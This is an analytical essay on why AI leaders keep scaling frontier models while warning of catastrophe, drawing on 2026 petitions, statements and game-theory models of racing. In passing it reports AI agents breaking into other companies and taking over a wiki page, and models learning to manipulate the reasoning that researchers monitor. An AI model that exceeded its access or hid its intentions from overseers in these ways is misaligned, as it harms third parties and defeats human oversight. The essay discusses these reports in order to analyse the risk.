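In a blog post of February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Eight years later he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the statement on extinction. The organisers kept it to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories, according to techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*. The signatories agreed only that reducing the risk should be a global priority, which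 someone could accept whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

In 2023 Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%, a figure that included people misusing AI and nations fighting over it. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Like McNaughton's percentages for Vietnam, these were impressions rather than calculations.

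### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), and he doubted that its institutions were ready. He was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, perhaps faster than people can follow. In another passage, which Lockwood reproduces on his website, he wrote that AI was perhaps one or two years away from building its next generation by itself.

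On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. According to Axios, Anthropic also became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

"Pacing the Frontier", the petition that AI employees published on 28 July, was more cautious. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow progress deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition.

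The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the entries were anonymous. Within days the total reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

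The signers are still a small part of the workforce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a tally that used LinkedIn to estimate each company's headcount and found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Nobody knows how many of the others disagreed, had not heard of the petition or did not want to put their names to it.

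The signatories' public comments show that they also disagreed with each other. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI down carelessly could do more harm than good, and wanted governments to plan for it before a crisis. Swante Scholz, also of Google, worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but wrote, "Right now I kind of wish it was harder."

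Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, accused the signatories of understating the danger. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed about its safety in a similar way. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but thought this was deliberate, because it let people sign without accepting any particular view of the risk. The petition is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but we can infer little from it about how frightened any one of them is.

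### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September several insiders made stronger claims under their own names, all of them in public.

| Date | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | No company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
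| 8 September | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | The chance that AI kills all humans within ten years is above 10% |
| 8 September | Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI at Anthropic | AI could cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, in the next few years |
| September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models |

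Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki explained why he was losing confidence that OpenAI could check whether its models are aligned. The models reason in words before they act, and researchers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI tries not to train the models on how the reasoning looks, since that could teach them to hide bad intentions. But the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without written reasoning. They also increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages.

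Coxon had signed the July petition while at Anthropic. After three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, he said both companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but defended Anthropic, which he believed was "trying its best". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

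In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies in July. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

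On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

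### Why the warnings did not lead them to stop

None of these executives concluded that their company should stop. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" because of its benefits to science, medicine and national security. Pachocki thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other dangerous AI, but he warned against using this to excuse recklessness. He also argued that progress on safety often depends on progress in capability. OpenAI could read its models' reasoning only because it had first built models that reasoned in words.

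Amodei gave the fullest explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejected the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful developers can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic lowers the overall risk by showing other companies that safe practices are possible. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

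A leader's estimate of the danger therefore doesn't show whether they think their own work makes it worse. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, carrying on looks safer if they believe it would be 12% without their company, but reckless if they believe it would be 8%. Hubinger estimated only the overall risk. Most of the argument is about what the risk would be without the company, and a leader has a strong motive to believe it would be higher, since the company's whole justification depends on that.

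Outsiders who share Amodei's fears often reject his conclusion. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

### What the companies did in the same months

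Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Five days earlier, it had called for a way to pause. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol by late July, although Nolan reports that it delayed the full release after US officials raised concerns about the model's abilities.

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules. Pachocki published his warning on 6 September. On 8 September OpenAI revealed that an even stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Both companies also held back some work during the autumn.

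The computing power used to train leading models grew rapidly in the years before these releases. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. Pachocki says OpenAI committed to using more computing power in about 2017, when several of its projects kept improving as they used more. The company then sought far more than it had planned, because it believed it could influence the effects of advanced AI only if it was at the frontier.

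OpenAI's research goals are harder to reconcile with its warnings than any single release is. Pachocki and Amodei both describe recursive self-improvement as a major danger, yet Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. OpenAI has given mathematics research a lower priority as a result. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said in the same announcement that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

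Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were already doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human researcher worked. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and the heaviest users spent more than $7,000. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale or pause, and agents needed human help with more than half of the longer tasks they completed.

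Pachocki also wants automated researchers to work on the alignment problem, so the goal does not simply contradict his warning. Kahn still finds the argument circular, because Pachocki's response to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. The argument is coherent if the systems make safety research advance faster than the danger grows, but Pachocki cautions that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

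### How much doubt is private?

Coxon made the most direct claim that the public hears a milder version of what insiders believe. He wrote, without naming anyone, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he heard "the same people express fear privately". Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, partly corroborated him by writing that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If Coxon is right, these insiders express fears in public that are milder than their private ones but consistent with them, whereas Johnson's private doubts contradicted his public confidence.

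Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That September he told the Guardian that many company leaders he had spoken to privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by competition. His account is second-hand, he did not identify the executives, and he was campaigning for the pause they supposedly favoured. At least one leader, Amodei, now says a pause made little sense at the time. Still, Tegmark's account closely resembles what more than 1,000 AI employees signed in 2026.

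Others who left have complained more about priorities than about hidden beliefs. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment work, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic and later signed the July petition.

Private papers are better evidence of leaders' views than recollections, and some have become public through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman, Brockman and others, sued the company over its move away from its non-profit origins. The case went to trial in 2026, and the evidence included Brockman's private journal. The passages reported so far concern money and control of the company, not doubts about safety. In 2017, for example, Brockman asked himself what would bring him a billion dollars and wrote about getting free of Musk. These entries are good evidence that profit and power mattered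 to him, but they don't show how dangerous he thinks AI is today.

An older document from the case does concern the danger. It is a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is consistent with the fears Altman had published three months earlier. But he was seeking Musk's support, and Musk had already publicly called AI a threat, so the email warrants the same caution as Johnson's calls to Russell.

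AI companies have shared their opinions about risk more openly than they have disclosed what has happened. Kahn reports that evidence emerged in early September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed. Employees also base their fears partly on unreleased models that outsiders cannot examine. Legislators may know that an executive is worried but lack the facts to judge whether the worry is justified.

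### Leaders who disagree, and the charge of marketing

Some prominent figures in the industry reject these fears. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival "complete B.S." He argued that language models lacked basic abilities such as planning and lasting memory. By contrast, Zhao wrote in his comment on the July petition that leading companies were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. A slowdown would make Nvidia's chips less valuable, so Huang's optimism deserves as much scrutiny as other people's warnings.

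Leaders within one company can also disagree. Altman said in a November interview that he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

Critics have long suspected that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement". The computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That forecast was wrong, which is a reason to doubt precise dates from insiders but doesn't show that they are insincere.

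Coxon replied that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's value, because he had resigned two months before any of his shares vested, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). Hubinger's post is also hard to explain as marketing, because he told the public that his employer had no plan for its most important safety problem. Altman's blog post is even harder to explain that way, because he had no AI product to sell in early 2015.

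A reputation for caution helps Anthropic compete for scarce researchers. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down.

Other critics say the companies want regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, instead says technology companies call for rules in public while paying lobbyists to defeat them. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or block mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Pachocki's essay, by contrast, endorses mandatory safety standards that outside auditors could enforce. A company might oppose a state bill because it prefers a single national law, but OpenAI's lobbying is stronger evidence than Pachocki's essay of which rules the company will accept now.

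## How far does competition explain continued scaling?

AI leaders who warn about the danger usually say they continue because of their rivals. They argue that if one company stopped, the others would carry on, so the world would be hardly any safer and someone worse might take the lead. Amodei writes that not building AI either gives up its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also blamed competition, and Anthropic has dropped an earlier pledge to pause unilaterally.

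### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Axios calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down. In an assurance game, each side would rather slow down if the other does too, and races only because it fears slowing down alone. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one company.

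| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 4 |
| It slows alone | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |

Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will slow. In the assurance game, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is better only if p is above two thirds. A company that puts the chance at 50% will race, even though it would prefer that both companies slow.

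Extra rivals make a joint slowdown harder. Suppose slowing pays off only if everyone does it, and a company has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing. The chance that all four slow is about 66%, just under the threshold for slowing, so the company races even though each rival is likely to slow.

The leaders' statements fit the assurance game better. Altman said that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest", and Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown would gain time without companies losing their commercial advantage. But these statements are weak evidence, because in both games a company that intends to race still gains if it persuades its rival to slow. Outsiders are also suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic reportedly filed to go public only days before it called for a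 way to pause.

The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company races even if it is certain its rival will slow, so somebody has to penalise racing. With these numbers, a penalty above 1 makes slowing the better choice if the rival keeps to an agreement to slow, and a penalty above 2 makes it the better choice whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, reliable evidence that rivals are slowing can be enough. A company needs to be at least two-thirds confident that its rival will slow before it slows too, and a penalty of only 0.5 would lower that threshold to one half.

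Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside every leading company is mainly a way to provide such evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for something similar when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

### How danger changes the game

The game the companies are in may depend on how dangerous AI is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm racing at full speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

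If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even while its rival raced. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last, as in the assurance game, and what each firm expects of the other helps determine which does. When the firms pace themselves, the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up, while the other firm keeps racing.

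A company that expects a disaster to destroy it along with everyone else has a selfish reason to hold back, so competition is a weaker explanation for the leaders who are most afraid. Such a company may still race if it thinks the disaster is unlikely or distant, or that its rivals have made secret progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. AI companies do keep models to themselves, as OpenAI did with the one that solved a Millennium Prize problem.

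### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that only one team can win. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

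A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival if a rival's AI works. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1. It gives the chance of disaster when every team has chosen its best response to the others.

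| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this model because each team is less likely to win. A team's lack of safety harms it only if it wins, so a team with a small chance of winning has less to lose by neglecting safety. Knowing rivals' progress also adds to the danger, because a leader who sees that a rival is close will reduce safety to stay ahead. With full information and an enmity of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

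The danger falls if teams dislike each other less, or if skill matters more than cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the three figures for two teams drop to 0%, 33% and 42%. These percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that only one team can win, whereas several companies now sell advanced AI. It applies better to a race for a system so powerful that nobody could catch up with its owner.

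Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about rivals is dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh conclude that it helps. They disagree because their models treat timing differently. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to lower it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can respond if one speeds up. AI companies release one model after another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to the present industry, though it would fit less well if one breakthrough could settle the race.

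In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but players were about as reckless at 90% as at 60%. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. However, players tended to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so, and when they were falling behind. These patterns need confirming, because the researchers looked for them only after their original predictions had failed. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much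 less risk people would take without one.

### The dollar auction

Rivalry can also make people pay more for a prize than it is worth. In *The Dollar Auction game* (1971), the economist Martin Shubik described an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the two highest bidders both have to pay what they bid. In an example from the blog Conversable Economist (2011), player A has bid 95 cents and player B has bid $1. The table shows how the bidding continues.

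| Next to decide | Loss from quitting | New bid | Loss if the new bid wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.95 | $1.05 | $0.05 |
| B | $1.00 | $1.10 | $0.10 |
| A | $1.05 | $1.15 | $0.15 |

However high the bidding has gone, the next bid adds only 10 cents to what the player will owe and could win the dollar, so it always looks like a chance to save 90 cents. It is a good bet whenever the rival is more than 10% likely to quit. If both players reason this way, neither quits. If A eventually wins at $1.15, the auctioneer collects $2.25 from the two players for a dollar.

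The psychologist Allan Teger ran the auction many times with real players and described the results in his 1980 book *Too Much Invested to Quit*. Bidding regularly went past a dollar. Players usually started by hoping to make money, but as the bids rose they cared more about limiting their losses, saving face and beating the other person.

Rational competition does not fully explain why bidders overpay in the dollar auction. Conversable Economist quotes Shubik's advice to hold the auction at a party "when spirits are high", before people start to calculate. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, proved that if all bidders play rationally, the auctioneer collects no more than a dollar on average. They also found that three bidders can do better than two, with the lowest bidder repeatedly leapfrogging the others and all three keeping some of the gain.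 When players regularly overpay, they probably misjudge each other or want something besides the dollar.

AI companies are like these bidders because they all have to pay, whichever one comes first, for computing power and research. But a company in second place still has a product to sell, and the companies expect an enormous prize. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. If its leaders believe anything close to that, they think they are still bidding less than the prize is worth. The auction also leaves out the public, who would share the harm from an AI disaster without having made a bid.

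### Races that turned out not to exist

All of these models assume there is a race. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, describes two occasions when American experts wrongly believed they were in one. The physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues urged the United States to develop an atomic bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, so the fear was reasonable. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme, partly because it would have taken three or four years and used materials and workers needed for other weapons.

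The American project was only getting started by then, and it continued after the threat had gone. In autumn 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and he resigned, the only scientist on the project to do so. The others kept working, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg was then working on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and believed he was helping to prevent a surprise attack. In June 1961 a secret intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty.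 The discovery did not stop the American build-up.

Belfield thinks the mistaken race brought forward the stockpiling of such missiles by about five years, and the invention of the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened without the race. He accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start work on the bomb, given what they knew. He also accepts that he chose the cases as warnings, not as a representative sample. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949. The cases give leaders a reason to check whether a rival is really racing, and to keep checking after their own project has started.

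### How close are the rivals now?

American companies are racing each other, as their quick succession of releases in 2026 shows. Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Karpf still thought Anthropic was winning. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, estimates that there are around five serious competitors, or perhaps just two. The gaps between the companies are small enough that one that stopped for a year could expect to lose its position. Outsiders cannot measure these gaps exactly because the companies often have not released their best models.

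China's models are only months behind American ones, but in January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was "several years behind" in making the most advanced chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Chips limit how many large models a country can train and run, so the United States may have more room to slow down than a comparison of models suggests.

Some of China's progress also depends on American progress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese firms were distilling American models, as Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. Distilling means training a model on a stronger model's answers. To the extent that Chinese companies rely on distillation, faster American development speeds them up, and an American slowdown would slow them down but not stop them, because they also do their own research.

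China's intentions are harder to judge than its models. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, found that as of early 2025 the Chinese Communist Party seemed more interested in particular uses of AI than in a race to superintelligence. A US congressional commission had recently recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but a journalist who examined its report found that it cited no evidence for its claims about China's aims. AI moves fast enough that this evidence is now old, and China could have changed course since.

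### Why the US government will not pause

The American government gives competition with China as its reason for not pausing. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said in September, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". In June he had called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

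President Trump has cited America's lead over China to argue against restraint. In May he postponed an order creating a voluntary review of new AI models, saying the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. Ferguson reports that Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. In September the White House reached an accord with the AI companies. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

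Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter, taken literally, puts enmity at 1 in Armstrong's model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who think this way could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. How much risk they should accept depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be and how much racing reduces the chance of one. If racing adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster, and a Chinese lead would be half as bad as a disaster, racing is worthwhile only if it makes that lead at least twenty percentage points less likely.

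Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated", because nobody has explained how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Mateusz similarly points out that the United States could not impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq, though it was far stronger than its opponents. Supporters of racing reply that AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a large one. If so, the winner would also be the first to risk losing control of it.

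In September Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Their dialogue also covers ways of testing models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it includes no commitment to slow down. Bessent's claim that China would not pause alone is plausible, but neither government has yet found out whether the other would accept a pause that both could verify.

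### Do competitors create the race they cite?

Companies that cite competition as a reason to keep scaling also helped create that competition. Altman wanted OpenAI to beat Google, and Anthropic grew out of OpenAI, so each new company gave the existing ones another rival. Karpf objects that Amodei is asking for restraint in a race his company is winning. Mateusz sees the same danger between countries, since an American crash programme might provoke the Chinese one it was meant to counter.

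Amodei concedes part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He replies that a leading company can also push others harder towards safer practices, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Competition is a better argument against quitting now than for having joined. Even if Anthropic made the race faster, closing the company would not undo that, and its staff and customers would probably go to its rivals. But a company can also slow down without quitting. One that leads by a few months could give up some of that lead and still be ahead, and the industry's temporary slowdowns in 2026 show that companies can sometimes hold back without waiting for everyone else. Competition therefore does much more to explain why no company stops for good than to explain how fast each one goes.

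## Does escalation of commitment explain anything more?

Escalation of commitment adds less to an explanation of AI companies' behaviour than the comparison with Vietnam might suggest. Competition explains why none of them stops for good, and profit or sincere belief could explain much of the same behaviour. Escalation may still help explain how founders interpret evidence about their own companies. The best test would compare founders with managers who took over later, but so far the founders are still in charge.

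### Does the definition fit?

Escalation requires past spending, bad news and a real choice. The commercial news about frontier AI is mostly good, unlike the news about the failing company in Staw's experiment. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing power bought at short notice. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, it made a profit.

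The classic definition therefore fits only if safety results count as the bad news. There is a good argument that they do for Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, gives the company's legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. If Anthropic's models become harder to control, it is failing at that purpose even if they sell well.

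Spaceflight offers a precedent for this kind of escalation. People in the American space industry use "go fever" to mean the urge to launch on time despite signs of trouble. They coined the term after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, when the programme was progressing rapidly towards the Moon.

### What four explanations predict

All the explanations predict that AI companies will keep scaling, so the fact that they do isn't evidence for one over another. The explanations differ more in their predictions about other things outsiders can observe. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of whether AI language models escalate, lists three common explanations for escalation in people: sunk costs, personal responsibility for the original choice, and a belief that the project is nearly finished. The predictions in the first column below follow from these three.

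| | Escalation of commitment | Competition | Profit | Sincere belief that building is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad safety news | Leaders play it down, especially if they started the project | Leaders slow down only if rivals do or the delay is short | Leaders fix whatever threatens sales | Leaders worry more and change their plans |
| Founders and later managers | Founders persist more | Little difference | Those with more to gain financially persist more | Founders persist more, because believers start companies |
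| Enforceable limits on everyone | Unclear | Support, if the limits bind rivals too | Support for cheap limits, opposition to costly ones | Support for limits they expect to work |
| Goals and safety thresholds | Thresholds loosen as spending grows and the goal gets closer | Thresholds loosen when rivals are close | Thresholds loosen when they would cost revenue | Both change in either direction as the evidence does |

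Escalation theory makes no clear prediction about enforceable limits. A leader attached to the project would want to protect it, but a limit imposed by law would let them stop without admitting a mistake.

The leaders' public reactions to bad safety news fit sincere belief better than escalation. In some escalation experiments, people who had started a project judged new information about it more favourably than others did. Amodei, by contrast, cited the break-ins by OpenAI's agents as a reason to slow the whole industry. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after those agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios reports. However, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's leaders have changed their minds about whether their own company should be building frontier AI. Self-justification would probably be strongest on that question, because the founders made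 that decision themselves, but leaders who had been right all along would not have changed their minds either.

**Founders and later managers.** Amodei, Altman and Brockman all helped found the companies they run, so nobody can compare them with successors who inherited the decision. This may not change soon at Anthropic. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although a separate trust elects most of the board.

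But some of OpenAI's early leaders left and started other AI companies. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and Musk and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, also started new companies. All three gave up a project in which they had invested years of work, so attachment to it cannot be what kept them building AI. They might have been committed to the larger idea, but it is simpler to suppose that they believed in it, wanted the rewards, or both.

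Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after rating it a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Escalation of commitment, competition and the profit motive would all lead companies to loosen their limits like this. Competition would also lead a company to tie its restraint to what its rivals do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but will not slow down on its own.

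The companies' goals are less useful for choosing between the four explanations. As the war went badly, McNaughton's stated aim shrank from containing China to avoiding humiliation. OpenAI had announced two goals together, an automated research intern and the larger goal of a full AI researcher. It reached the first and kept the second. A company whose plans were working would keep its larger goal under any of the four explanations.

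### Contracts and the short life of a model

Financial commitments give AI companies a more concrete reason to continue. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. At the third quarter's rate, the company would take 13 years to bring in that much revenue, so it needs to keep growing.

Anthropic's customers have promised much less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic would still owe much of its computing bill. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet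 its commitments.

These commitments are not sunk costs, because Anthropic has not yet paid the money. Imagine two companies that each have $20 billion in the bank. One has already spent $50 billion on computing. The other has signed a contract to pay $50 billion over the next few years. Each will earn $60 billion over that period if it keeps scaling and $25 billion if it pauses.

| Cash at the end of the period | $50 billion already spent | $50 billion owed under a contract |
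|---|---|---|
| Keep scaling | $80 billion | $30 billion |
| Pause | $45 billion | −$5 billion |
| Advantage of scaling | $35 billion | $35 billion |

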